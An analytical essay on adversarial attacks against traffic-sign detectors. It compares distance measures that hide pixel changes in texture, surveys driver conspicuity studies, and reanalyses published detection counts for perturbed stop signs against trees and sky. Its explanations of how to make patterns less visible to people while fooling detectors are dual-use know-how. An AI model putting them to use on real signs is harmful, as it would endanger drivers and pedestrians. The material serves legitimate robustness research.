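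Suppose an attacker changes 100 pixels by 10 levels each. The pixels could lie on flat red, where camera noise gives neighbouring pixels a standard deviation of 1 level, or on a busy texture, where the standard deviation is 40 levels.

| | Flat red | Busy texture |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 100 | 100 |
| L∞ distance | 10 | 10 |
| Local standard deviation | 1 | 40 |
| Change divided by local standard deviation | 10 | 0.25 |

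Both distances are the same for the two surfaces. Relative to the variation already there, however, the change on red is 40 times larger.

Pictures in several papers show that pixel changes are easier to see on plain surfaces than on textured ones. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) changed ten pixels of a photograph by a fixed amount. The changes were hard to find on a cluttered desk but noticeable on a plain black bag. *GreedyFool* (2020) makes the same comparison with three-by-three-pixel blocks on smooth and textured areas.

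The number of changed pixels is also a poor measure of visibility. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows one attack that alters only 0.04% of a picture's pixels but leaves obvious specks. Another alters 2.7%, but the changes are practically invisible because the attack chooses where to put them. Croce and Hein also explain why a single L∞ limit for a whole picture works badly. The limit has to be tiny to keep changes invisible in areas of even colour such as sky, where people notice almost any variation. Nearly all of a stop sign is evenly coloured too, so changes to it are similarly easy to see.

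Pixel distances also don't depend on how the changed pixels are arranged. The 100 changed pixels in the example could be scattered or form one solid square without affecting either distance. The solid square is easier to see from far away and, for the reasons given in the previous section, more likely to reach the model.

### Distances that allow for texture

Luo and colleagues adjust the distance by dividing each change by the local standard deviation. They take the pixel and its eight neighbours, calculate the standard deviation $SD(x_i)$ of the nine values, and define

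$$D=\sum_i \frac{\delta_i}{SD(x_i)}$$

with $\delta_i$ as the size of the change. In the worked example, this distance is 1,000 on the flat red and 25 on the busy texture. The attack then repeatedly alters the pixels that do most for the wrong answer per unit of visibility, and stops when $D$ reaches a limit that the user has chosen for that picture.

Croce and Hein instead set a separate limit for each pixel. For a grey picture, the new value must satisfy

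$$y_i=x_i+\lambda_i\sigma_i,\qquad -\kappa\le\lambda_i\le\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $\sigma_i$ is a measure of local variation. To find $\sigma_i$, the computer calculates the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, does the same vertically, and takes the square root of the smaller result. A pixel that matches its neighbours in either direction cannot change at all. This rules out flat areas and also straight horizontal and vertical edges, where Croce and Hein say changes are easy to spot.

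On a clean drawing of a stop sign, that rule would forbid any change in the red areas, inside the letters or along the straight strokes of the T. It would allow changes only along the curves of the S, O and P and the slanting sides of the border, and these would be thin lines that a camera can't make out beyond a short distance. Croce and Hein designed their rule for image files, where it allowed enough change to fool standard classifiers 50–70% of the time, but it would allow far less on a printed sign.

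The two methods give different estimates of how much texture helps hide a change. When the standard deviation rises from 1 to 40, a change can be 40 times as large and still get the same score under Luo and colleagues' distance. Croce and Hein's square root allows changes about 6 times as large. Legge and Foley's exponent of 0.62 gives a factor of about 10, although their formula was not meant for a surface as flat as the red one. The proportional rule from natural scenes is closer to Luo and colleagues' result. All four imply that a stop sign's red face hides changes far less well than the texture does.

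A just-noticeable-difference model, which is more elaborate, predicts the smallest change a person would see in each small area of a picture. The attacker can compare the actual change with that prediction. According to *Modeling of human perception for near-threshold local distortion in natural images*, visibility depends on masking, the eye's adaptation to the light level, and its varying sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. A local standard deviation measures only masking, and only crudely, because nine neighbouring pixels contain no information about broad shapes.

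A learned perceptual distance compares a neural network's internal responses to the original and altered pictures, rather than the pixels. In LPIPS, the best-known example, researchers weighted those responses to match people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looked closer to an original.

Such a distance may not reproduce masking. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, from January 2026, proposes checking networks directly with calibrated test pictures. One set places noise patches of increasing contrast on noise backgrounds of increasing strength. To people, the patches look weaker on stronger backgrounds, and a network with human-like vision should show the same decline.

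*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (2018) gives an earlier reason for caution. It describes a standard model of visual processing that was tuned to match people's ratings in a large database of distorted photographs, but failed to reproduce basic cross-masking, in which one pattern hides a different one. Photographs contain so many things at once that a model can predict the ratings well and still get a simple case wrong. A plain sign with a pattern on it looks more like the simple images used in vision laboratories than like most photographs, so a distance's good score on photographs is weak evidence of how it will perform on signs.

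There is less evidence about how well the distances used in attacks match human judgement. Luo and colleagues compare sample pictures with those from older attacks and judge their own changes the least visible, but the pictures are handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues worked with full-size road signs in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They found that neither the L2 distance nor the plain sum of the changes reflected visibility well enough, so they also inspected the signs by eye before choosing which to print.

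### Changing only the red

Chen and colleagues kept the white lettering of their stop signs unchanged so that people could still read them. They reason that people tend to be more sensitive to colour changes on lighter-coloured objects, which the L2 distance does not reflect.

Chen and colleagues cite no source for their claim about lighter objects, and the evidence on brightness suggests the opposite. A fixed change in luminance is a smaller fraction of a bright surface's luminance than of a dark one's, and in the natural-scene experiments the threshold rose with background luminance. But their claim is about colour, so it may still be right, and a faint tint on white paper is certainly easy to notice.

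A better justification for the rule is that white letters contrast so strongly with a mostly dark or reddish background that they stay readable even when blotches cover it. Chen and colleagues preserved this contrast, so they could use larger perturbations, which worked better in real conditions, while keeping the word STOP readable.

The rule keeps a sign recognisable but does little to hide the pattern, which now lies entirely on the red. The researchers also chose the penalty weight by hand for each target, trying to keep the face as red as possible. Even so, they say one of the signs designed to pass for a sports ball looks as though someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball on its upper right. An attacker who wants the sign to look unaltered needs something else.

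### Removing the colour

Morgulis and colleagues attacked speed-limit signs, which they describe as typically black digits on white. They found that patterns had to change the signs fairly aggressively to also work on a commercial sign-recognition system in a real car. On a black-and-white sign, any new colour could immediately look out of place and suggest tampering.

The L2 distance gives the attacker the wrong incentive here. Imagine a circle of 100 pixels on a white sign. To tint it red, the computer lowers the green and blue values, say by 30 levels each, for an L2 distance of about 424. To make it light grey, the computer lowers red, green and blue by 30 levels each, for a distance of about 520. The red circle is more noticeable, but the distance penalty favours it. (Morgulis and colleagues give a similar example, though they describe the red circle as a change to one channel. On pure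 white it takes two.)

They therefore added a greyscale penalty:

$$L_{gs}=\frac{1}{2HW}\Big(\lVert\varepsilon_R-\varepsilon_G\rVert_2+\lVert\varepsilon_R-\varepsilon_B\rVert_2\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$, $\varepsilon_G$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the changes to the red, green and blue values, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image in pixels. The penalty is zero if all three values change equally at every pixel, so it applies to the red circle but not the grey one.

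The full problem is

$$\min_{\varepsilon}\;\; c\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\tilde L_i\;+\;\max\big(\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2,\varepsilon_{\min}\big)\;+\;c_{gs}L_{gs}$$

Each $\tilde L_i$ measures how far the classifier is from the attacker's chosen answer in one of $B$ random views, where $B$ is usually 32. Here $c$ weights the attack, so a larger $c$ gives a stronger and more visible pattern, whereas in Chen and colleagues' formula it has the opposite effect. The formula doesn't penalize changes smaller than $\varepsilon_{\min}$, because they might disappear when the pattern is enlarged to the size of a real sign. The best results came from making $c_{gs}$ much larger than $c$, which in practice rules out colour.

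The distance measure also affected how the signs looked. Penalising the plain sum of the changes usually gave a few strong marks, while the L2 distance gave smooth changes spread over larger areas. Morgulis and colleagues preferred the smooth changes and thought that, in shades of grey, they could pass for natural wear or sun damage.

That judgement about suspicion is plausible, but grey smudges on a flat white surface still change its brightness. The penalty doesn't shrink the smudges or add texture that would mask them, so a person who compares the sign with a clean one should have little trouble finding them.

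The idea only partly works on stop signs. Changing all three colour values equally turns red into pink or dark red, which could look like fading or dirt, and avoids the greens and blues that would look strangest on a stop sign. But a pink patch several centimetres wide is still easy to see on an otherwise even red face.

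## How the scene behind a sign affects whether people see it

People can only notice a pattern on a stop sign if they notice the sign. A sign's conspicuity is how likely people are to notice it, which depends on the surroundings as well as the sign. Traffic engineers have studied conspicuity for decades, but with ordinary signs, so applying their results to adversarial ones takes some inference.

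### Glances, memory and angles

*Traffic Control Device Conspicuity* (Inman, Balk and Perez, 2013), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, found no agreed way to measure conspicuity.

One way to test whether drivers see a sign is to track their eyes, but people can look at a sign without taking it in. In a 1988 Finnish study that Inman and colleagues describe, 62% of drivers looked at a sign warning of a pedestrian crossing ahead, but only 8% could recall it moments later.

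Asking drivers which signs they remember doesn't reliably show which ones they saw, because they remember what matters to them. Swedish researchers stopped more than 5,000 drivers about a minute after they had passed a sign. At the same spot, 76% remembered a speed limit and 26% remembered a pedestrian-crossing warning. Drivers may also respond to signs they can't recall. In a later Finnish experiment, drivers slowed by about 6 mph at a speed-limit sign whether or not they remembered it.

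Inman and colleagues recorded both where drivers looked and whether they could identify signs they had just passed on a 34-mile drive near Washington, DC. Drivers who had not looked directly at a speed-limit or warning sign could still identify it 56% of the time, though some may have guessed the speed limit from the appearance of the road. Drivers who had looked at a sign failed to identify it 21% of the time, even though they were asked only about two seconds after passing it.

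People are also more likely to notice a sign if they are looking for it. In a 1984 study, researchers placed 35 plain disks along a road near Melbourne. Drivers who reported whatever caught their attention mentioned 20% of the disks, while drivers told to look for disks and traffic signs reported 63%. Those searching found about 80% of the disks in residential areas but only 40% in commercial ones. Clutter is a likely reason, though heavier traffic may have contributed.

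Chen and colleagues called the stop sign in front of the tree hard to see, even though they knew it was there. A driver who wasn't expecting a stop sign would probably find it even harder to see. But people often miss ordinary stop signs too. When another Australian team showed people photographs of roads for half a second each, the viewers reported the stop signs 62% of the time and crossroads warnings 91% of the time.

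A more direct measure of conspicuity is the largest angle by which people can look away from a sign and still detect it.

### Looking away from a sign

Inman and Philips, in *Traffic Sign Detection and Identification*, measured this angle for a black-and-white speed-limit sign and for a pedestrian warning sign in yellow and in fluorescent yellow-green. Thirteen licensed drivers sat in a simulator facing a curved screen. In each trial they looked at a cross for one second, saw a road scene for 0.1 seconds and said whether it contained the sign.

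The researchers set the position of the cross with a staircase procedure. Each scene appeared four times in a block, twice with the sign and twice without. If a driver got all four right, the cross moved 3 degrees farther from the sign for the next block. After any mistake, it moved 3 degrees closer. This continued until the direction had changed at least five times for every scene. The researchers then averaged the angles at which it changed, leaving out the first.

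The procedure settles near the angle at which a driver gets all four answers right half the time. If the four answers are independent, the driver gets each one right about 84% of the time, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

| Surroundings | Mean detection angle, all three signs |
|---|---|
| Copse (a small group of trees) | 54° |
| Suburban road | 51° |
| Parking lot | 39° |
| Urban road | 29° |

The difference between the copse and the suburban road was not statistically significant. The simulator could not measure angles above 60 degrees because the car's windscreen pillar blocked the screen. Several drivers reached that limit, so the true averages for the easier scenes may be higher.

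The surroundings affected the speed-limit sign most. Its average angle was 36 degrees, compared with 45 for the yellow warning sign and 50 for the fluorescent one, and it fell to about 20 in the least favourable surroundings. In a longer report of the same experiment, Inman and colleagues describe the speed-limit sign as about half as detectable in light or cluttered surroundings as in dark, uncluttered ones. A white rectangle could be confused with the many pale objects in a parking lot, which are mostly absent from a copse.

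The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. The same 13 people stood 85 feet from real signs set against the same trees or parking lot. They pointed at each sign, then slowly swung their arm and gaze to the left until they could no longer detect it. The overall difference between the two settings was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The speed-limit sign did significantly worse than the fluorescent sign in front of the parking lot, but not in front of the trees. On the 34-mile drive, the surroundings had no predictable effect on glances or recall.

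All these angles are probably larger than they would be in traffic, because the people in the detection tests had no other task and, outdoors, already knew where the sign was.

Inman and Philips also tested whether people could read signs without looking straight at them. Twelve drivers saw one of five speed limits, or one of five written warnings, for 0.15 seconds in six road scenes. The scene had no significant effect on reading the speed limits. It had a small effect on reading the warnings, but the researchers could not link that effect to clutter or anything else. The angle between the sign and where drivers were looking mattered much more. Drivers read over 80% of the speed limits correctly at angles up to 9 degrees, and did worse beyond that.

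A tree behind an adversarial stop sign probably affects mainly whether people find the sign. Once they have found it, their ability to read it depends mostly on how the attacker has altered its face.

### White signs against trees and cars

The researchers measured the brightness of the outdoor signs and of the areas just beside them. These measurements give the Weber contrast between the white part of the speed-limit sign and its surroundings.

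| | Trees | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|
| White part of the sign (cd/m²) | 1,900 | 2,910 |
| Area beside the sign (cd/m²) | 366 | 899 |
| Weber contrast | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The sign was brighter in front of the parking lot, but its surroundings were brighter too, and its contrast was only about half as large. This is consistent with the detection angles.

However, it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reflections from nearby car windows exceeded 288,000 cd/m², about 100 times the luminance of the white sign, so the parking lot's average leaves out a lot of what drivers saw. The researchers also took the measurements only once, although the clouds varied between sessions.

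On the laboratory screen, the yellow areas of the warning sign were slightly dimmer than the white of the speed-limit sign (6.8 against 7.8 cd/m²), yet people detected the warning sign from farther off to the side. It was a little larger, which may have helped, but colour is the more obvious difference. Inman and colleagues concluded that the shapes and colours in the surroundings seemed to matter more than the size of the contrast.

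*Traffic signage conspicuity* (Sunjoto and Unwin, 2017) also found that brightness had little effect by day. In the study, 24 people viewed day and night versions of eight London street scenes, each for a fifth of a second. The contrast between a sign and its immediate surroundings accounted for about 10% of the variation in how many people detected it by day, and 28% at night. Sign size mattered more in both conditions.

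They could not show that complex scenes made signs harder to find, but the eight scenes were too similar to test this well. They suggest that nearby objects similar to the sign in size, shape or colour may matter most. If so, a stop sign would be harder to spot beside a red awning than beside a blue one in an equally cluttered scene.

### Red signs against trees

No matching measurements exist for a stop sign, but official limits on sign materials allow an estimate. *Traffic Control Devices on Federal-Aid and Other Streets and Highways* (1983), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, recommends daytime luminance factors for reflective sheeting. A luminance factor is a surface's brightness as a percentage of the brightness of a perfect white surface in the same light. Red sheeting of the more common older types should have a factor between 2.5% and 12%, and white sheeting at least 27%. For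 another group of materials, the range for red is 3% to 15% and the minimum for white is 40%.

If a red sign stood where the speed-limit sign did, its luminance would be roughly

$$L_{\text{red}}=L_{\text{white}}\times\frac{Y_{\text{red}}}{Y_{\text{white}}}$$

where $L_{\text{white}}$ is the measured luminance of the white sign and the $Y$ values are the luminance factors. For the darkest permitted red in the first group, that is 1,900 × 2.5/27, or 176 cd/m², which is less than half the luminance of the trees. The brightest permitted red would be 844 cd/m², more than twice as bright as the trees. The table gives the resulting contrasts. A negative number means that the red is darker than its surroundings.

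| Red and white luminance factors | Contrast with trees | Contrast with parking lot |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% and 27% | −0.52 | −0.70 |
| 12% and 27% | 1.31 | 0.44 |
| 3% and 40% | −0.61 | −0.76 |
| 15% and 40% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The white sign was more than five times as bright as the trees. With white at 27%, a red of 5.2% would match the trees exactly, so a red sign face could be darker than the trees, brighter or about the same.

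These estimates for red are on the high side because the regulations set no maximum for white. If the white sheeting on the measured sign reflected more than the minimum, a given red would be darker relative to it. The trees' luminance comes from a single copse, and sunlit leaves behind a shaded sign would give very different numbers. The Federal Highway Administration's *Daytime Color Appearance of Retroreflective Traffic Control Sign Materials* (2013) reports that reflective sheeting looks duller and less vivid by day than an ordinary surface of the same colour. None of these limits apply to the ink on a poster.

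### Lettering, border and hue

If the red is about as bright as the leaves, the sign has to stand out in other ways. One is its white lettering and border. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that white covers a fifth of the face. From far enough away for the letters to blur into the red, the average contrast of the face with the trees is

$$C_{\text{face}}=0.2\times4.2+0.8\times C_{\text{red}}$$

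The white contributes 0.84 in every case. If the red matches the trees, only the white creates brightness contrast. With the brightest red in the first group, the total is 1.89, less than half of it from the white. With the darkest red, the total falls to 0.42, because the dark red cancels about half the effect of the white. Up close, the parts no longer blur together, and a dark red makes the white letters stand out more.

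A border probably helps partly by making the sign larger. Sunjoto and Unwin cite a 1986 study in which borders made signs more conspicuous, but bordered signs were not significantly more conspicuous than plain signs of the same overall size.

A sign can also stand out by its hue, as red differs strongly from green leaves even when the two are equally bright. Buonarosa and Sayer (2007), in *Seasonal variations in conspicuity of high-visibility garments*, had people drive a 29 km route and look for pedestrians in safety clothing. Their analysis suggests that contrast with natural surroundings in colour may matter more than contrast in brightness for fluorescent red-orange clothing, while brightness contrast may matter more for yellow-green clothing. Ordinary stop signs aren't fluorescent, though, and Zwahlen and Schnell (1997), in *Visual Detection and Recognition of Fluorescent Color Targets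 Versus Nonfluorescent Color Targets*, found that people in a parked car detected fluorescent targets off to one side considerably better than nonfluorescent ones.

People can still use hue when they are not looking straight at a sign, though colour vision gets worse towards the edge of the visual field. Newton and Eskew (2003) tested spots 2 degrees wide, about the size of a stop sign seen from 70 feet, at 18 degrees from the centre of gaze. Observers were less sensitive to green than to red, by an amount that varied from person to person. Inman and colleagues cite evidence that some colour vision for large targets remains out to at least 50 degrees. A driver with red-green colour blindness would have to rely more on the sign's white parts and shape.

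### What a pattern removes

An adversarial pattern can change the brightness of a sign's red areas, their hue or both. Darkening the red areas can bring their brightness closer to that of the trees behind the sign or further from it, depending on how bright they were to begin with. Suppose a pattern halves their average luminance. If they started at the bright end of the permitted range, their contrast with the trees falls from 1.31 to 0.15, so the two are almost equally bright. If they started at the dark end, the contrast goes from −0.52 to −0.76, and they stand out more as a dark shape.

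Recolouring the red is more damaging in front of trees because it removes the difference in hue. The regulations define permitted colours by their position on a standard chart, where every permitted red has a horizontal coordinate of at least 0.565 and neutral grey in daylight is at about 0.31. If a pattern replaces half of a typical red, at 0.64, with equally bright grey patches, the mixture is at about 0.48 when seen from far enough away that the patches blur together. That is roughly halfway to grey and well outside the range for a red sign, although the average brightness hasn't changed. Green patches would pull the colour closer to that of the leaves.

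Chen and colleagues' rule of leaving the letters unchanged therefore also preserves the part of the sign that contrasts most reliably with foliage. A pattern that dulls the white as well could make the sign very hard for a driver to notice in front of a tree.

The same pattern might do little harm in front of a bright sky, where even a greyish face would probably still look like a dark octagon. Contrast depends on both the sign and the scene, so Inman and Philips' results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' description of trees as low contrast. A white sign was easy to find against trees because white is much brighter than leaves. A red sign may be no brighter than leaves, and a recoloured one may also lose its difference in hue.

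### Scoring a sign against its surroundings

Lu and colleagues wrote about texture contrast, which also includes differences in fine pattern. In *Estimation of Traffic Sign Visibility Toward Smart Driver Assistance*, Doman, Deguchi and colleagues built a visibility score that accounts for these differences. They wanted a car to alert its driver only to signs that were easy to miss.

Their program divides the surroundings into regions of similar colour and compares the sign with each region in three ways:

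$$X_1=\sqrt{(R_s-R_b)^2+(G_s-G_b)^2+(B_s-B_b)^2},\qquad X_2=|E_s-E_b|$$

Here $s$ is the sign and $b$ is one region of the surroundings. $X_1$ is the difference in average colour, $X_2$ is the difference in average edge strength, which is higher for busier textures, and $X_3$ is the difference in the whole distribution of colours. The program averages each quantity over all the regions, giving more weight to large and nearby ones, and combines the three averages into one score. The weights can vary with the type of sign.

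The edge term shows how a pattern could make a sign harder to see in one place and easier to see in another. As an invented example, a plain red face might have an edge strength of 0.2 and a heavily patterned one 0.6.

| Surroundings | Difference for the plain face | Difference for the patterned face |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves (edge strength 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Clear sky (edge strength 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

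By this measure, the pattern makes the sign harder to see against leaves and easier to see against the sky. The pattern may also change the colour term. If it changes the average colour of the sign's face from (200, 30, 40) to (130, 60, 50), and the leaves are (60, 90, 40), the difference $X_1$ falls from about 152 to 77.

Doman and colleagues checked the score with 20 people, who each compared 100 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair showed the same type of Japanese sign pasted into different surroundings, and people chose the more visible one or said it was hard to tell. The score agreed with people's choices for 574 of 720 pairs, or 80%. An adapted version of an older method did almost as well using only average colour, at 77%.

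If the paper lists its results in the same order as its pictures of the signs, agreement was highest for the stop sign, at 83%. The best weights for that sign were 40% for average colour and 60% for edges, whereas average colour had the largest weight for the other five types. This would be only weak evidence that busy surroundings are a particular problem for stop signs, because the researchers chose the weights that best fitted the same answers they used to test the score. With one set of weights for all signs, which gave edges only 10%, agreement for that sign was still 79%.

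The human answers are also sparse. The 2,000 answers cover at least 720 pairs, an average of fewer than three per pair, so "agreement" must often mean that one or two people made the same choice. Comparing two still pictures side by side is also very different from noticing a sign while driving.

### Models that learn what a sign looks like

A widely used 1998 model of visual attention produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture likely to attract the eye, but it doesn't account for what the viewer is looking for. Simon, Tarel and Brémond argue in *Towards the Estimation of Conspicuity with Visual Priors* (2008) that this approach fails for drivers. In their example road scene, the model marked the sky and buildings, which a driver has little reason to examine.

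They trained a classifier to recognise "no entry" signs instead, using 177 examples of the sign and 106,139 of other things. The program moves windows of several sizes across a picture and gives each one a confidence score:

$$C(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)+b$$

Here $x$ describes the colours in the window and $x_i$ the colours in one of the training examples. $K$ measures how similar the two are, and $y_i$ is +1 if the example is a sign and −1 if it isn't. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. Each point in the picture then takes the highest positive score of any window that covers it. The resulting map is supposed to show how conspicuous each point is to someone looking for that sign.

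Colour was far more useful to this model than shape. Edge directions in a window gave poor maps when used alone, and a simple count of colours gave the best results in most tests. A "no entry" sign is red and white like a stop sign, so a similar model for stop signs would probably give a lower score to a sign face that had lost much of its red.

Simon and colleagues compared their maps with the eye movements of only three people, who were counting "no entry" signs, and called the results preliminary. The viewers counted three signs in one picture after looking directly at only two, so their eye movements did not show everything they had seen. In a 2009 paper, *Alerting the Drivers about Road Signs with Poor Visual Saliency*, the same researchers added the size of the sign to the model and reported a good fit with human perception in another eye-tracking experiment.

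Such a model is harder to trust on adversarial signs because it treats a classifier's confidence as a measure of how easily people will find the sign. That may be reasonable for ordinary signs, but a low score for an adversarial sign might only mean that the pattern fools this classifier too. Nagoya's simpler comparison of colours and edges is less prone to this problem, but its weights come from people looking at clean signs. Finding out whether drivers would miss the sign in front of the tree would require showing them both that sign and an ordinary stop sign in the same place.

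## How the scene behind a sign affects whether detectors find it

Nobody in the tree dispute showed drivers the perturbed sign and an ordinary one in the same place, but a detector was tested on something close to that. In 2017, Lu and colleagues recorded their printed signs while driving past them, and most of the recordings also had an unaltered stop sign near the printed one. The background was trees in some recordings and sky in others.

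The researchers published detection counts for each printed sign, split by scene, distance and brightness, but no totals by scene. The totals below are sums of those counts. They match the paper's overall totals, except that the first sign's counts add up to 120 detections, while the paper's total is 121.

### Trees and sky in the drive-by videos

A simple measure of what a pattern does in a particular scene is

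$$E=C-P$$

where $C$ is the detection rate for the unaltered sign in that scene and $P$ is the rate for the perturbed one. If $E$ is zero, the detector does as well with the pattern as without it. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, with effects calculated from unrounded rates.

| Printed sign | Scene | Detections of the unaltered sign | Detections of the perturbed sign | Effect of the attack |
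|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Trees | 80 of 81 (99%) | 58 of 81 (72%) | 27 points |
| First | Sky | 29 of 106 (27%) | 62 of 104 (60%) | −32 points |
| Second | Trees | 34 of 37 (92%) | 26 of 79 (33%) | 59 points |
| Second | Sky | 43 of 122 (35%) | 60 of 122 (49%) | −14 points |
| Extreme | Trees | 71 of 77 (92%) | 13 of 77 (17%) | 75 points |
| Extreme | Sky | 80 of 128 (62.5%) | 65 of 132 (49%) | 13 points |

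Each printed sign came in a darker and a brighter version. For the second sign in front of trees, only the brighter version had an unaltered sign for comparison. Faster R-CNN detected the brighter version in 16 of 37 frames, so the effect is 49 points instead of 59.

Chen and colleagues objected that the extreme sign was hard to see because its perturbation was large and it contrasted poorly with the background. Faster R-CNN detected 92% of unaltered signs against the same background, although they were smaller, so the trees alone probably did not hide the extreme sign.

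The pattern alone doesn't explain the result either, because its effect depended on the background. With sky behind the sign, Faster R-CNN detected the extreme sign in about half the frames, and the effect of the attack was 13 points instead of 75.

The pattern and the trees together seem to have kept the detector from finding the sign, and there are two possible explanations. The pattern might resemble something the detector has learned to treat as foliage or as no object at all, while people still see a stop sign. Or it might make the sign blend into the leaves for people too, as dull paint would. Chen and colleagues' objection is closer to the second explanation. Detection counts don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include what people saw.

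The negative effects in the table suggest that the sky figures may be unreliable. They are much more likely to come from a comparison biased against the unaltered signs than from the first two patterns making a stop sign easier to detect.

### Smaller signs in different spots

The perturbed signs were 30 inches across and the unaltered ones 20, so the unaltered signs had 44% of the perturbed signs' area. At 200 feet, on the example camera with 32 pixels per degree, a 20-inch sign would be about 15 pixels wide and a 30-inch sign about 23.

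Small signs are considerably harder to recognize. In their October 2017 note, Lu and colleagues had themselves reported that both YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected small stop signs less accurately. Newer models still have this problem. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that every classifier was less accurate on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels than on the full test set.

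The handicap makes the attacks look weaker than they were. The effect is small against trees, because Faster R-CNN detected nearly all the small signs there. Against the sky, it missed them in most frames in five of the six sets of recordings, so there were few detections left for the attack to prevent.

It is still possible to set limits on the true effects. Suppose Faster R-CNN would have detected a 30-inch unaltered sign at least as often as the 20-inch one, and at most in every frame. The effect of each pattern then lies in these ranges:

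| Printed sign | Trees | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 to 28 points | −32 to 40 points |
| Second | 59 to 67 points | −14 to 51 points |
| Extreme | 75 to 83 points | 13 to 51 points |

On this assumption, the extreme pattern's effect was at least 24 points larger against trees than against the sky. The first pattern may have had a larger effect against the sky, and Faster R-CNN detected that perturbed sign more often in front of trees. For the second sign, the ranges do not quite overlap, but if only the brighter version counts, they become 49 to 57 points for trees and −22 to 47 for sky, which are too close to support a conclusion.

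The unaltered sign also stood near the perturbed one, so it may have had a lighter patch of leaves behind it or faced the camera at a slightly different angle. The ranges above are based on the assumption that these differences had no effect.

### Different recordings and distances

Detection rates varied between recordings even when the kind of scene was the same. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN detected the unaltered sign in 60 of 67 frames from the recordings of the darker extreme sign, but in only 20 of 61 frames from those of the brighter one. The unaltered sign had no pattern in either case, so something else must have changed, probably the light. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright sky can leave a sign in front of it very dark.

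The darker version therefore gives the most usable comparison, because Faster R-CNN could find the unaltered sign in both scenes.

| Distance | Trees, unaltered | Trees, perturbed | Sky, unaltered | Sky, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 17 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 20 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
| Medium | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Near | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 27 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Overall, the effect of the attack was 71 points against trees and 25 against the sky. But a larger share of the sky frames were taken from nearby, where the attack rarely worked. When each distance is weighted equally, the effects are 66 and 34 points, so the different mix of distances explains part of the gap.

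At medium distance, the pattern hid the sign about equally well in both scenes, so the attack evidently did not need a tree behind the sign to work. The results differed most when the sign was far away, where Faster R-CNN never detected the perturbed sign against trees but detected it in about half the frames against the sky. The pattern may blur into a dull average colour at that distance, so that the sign loses its contrast with the leaves, or the two recordings may have differed in some way unrelated to the trees.

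There were few recordings, and consecutive video frames look almost the same, so the counts contain much less information than their size suggests. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ is the average number per video and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same video. If the 77 tree frames of the extreme sign came from two videos and the correlation was 0.3, they would be worth about six independent frames. An ordinary significance test that treated them as 77 separate trials would be far too confident.

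### The patterns pasted into video

The digital tests avoid some of these problems. Lu and colleagues pasted the first two patterns over real stop signs in 110 video frames, so the perturbed and unaltered signs had the same size, position and surroundings. The background was trees in 45 frames and sky in 65, and both groups had the same proportions of far, medium and near frames.

Faster R-CNN detected the original sign in all 110 frames. With each of two patterns pasted into every frame, it detected the sign in 7 of the 90 resulting images against trees and 4 of the 130 against the sky. The scene made almost no difference when the patterns were used without printing against the detector they were designed for.

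YOLO gave a very different result, detecting the signs in 41 of 90 cases (46%) against trees and 117 of 130 (90%) against the sky. The researchers had computed the patterns against Faster R-CNN, so this tested whether the attack carried over to another model. They concluded that it did, especially when the background was a tree.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because they gave no detection rate for YOLO on the original signs. YOLO may have missed some of those against trees as well. The gap between scenes was also uneven across the videos:

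| Videos | Trees | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the patterns | 16 of 50 (32%) | 62 of 70 (89%) |
| Used to decide when to stop | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Used only for testing | 16 of 20 (80%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |

In the videos used only for testing, YOLO detected the perturbed sign in most of the 20 cases where trees were behind it. At five frames per video, these cases come from only two videos, too few to show that the effect disappears in new places. But the result shows that the overall figure depends heavily on which trees happened to be in which videos.

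The difference also disappeared when the first two signs were printed. YOLO detected them in 116 of 160 frames (73%) against trees and 167 of 226 (74%) against the sky. But it detected the printed extreme sign in 21 of 77 frames (27%) against trees and 84 of 132 (64%) against the sky. Both detectors therefore found the printed extreme sign less often in front of trees. For the two weaker patterns, the effect of the scene depended on the detector and on whether the pattern was printed.

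### Counting only the views where the unaltered sign works

A fair test has to set aside failures that would have happened without the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues built this into the success rate for their RP2 signs:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}\{f(A(c^{d,g}))=y^{*}\ \text{and}\ f(c^{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}\{f(c^{d,g})=y\}}$$

Here $c^{d,g}$ is a picture of the unaltered sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, and $A(c^{d,g})$ is a picture of the perturbed sign from the same position. The model is $f$, the correct label is $y$ and the label the attacker wants is $y^{*}$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\ \}$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For an untargeted attack, the first condition becomes $f(A(c^{d,g}))\neq y$.

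The denominator counts only the views in which the model reads the unaltered sign correctly. The numerator counts how many of those the pattern turns into the intended error.

Suppose the model reads the unaltered sign correctly in 12 of 20 views. It misreads the perturbed sign in 15 of the 20, including 8 of those 12. The raw success rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, but RP2's rule gives 8 out of 12, or 67%. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), another paper on attacking detectors, used the raw rate, dividing successful frames by all frames in a video.

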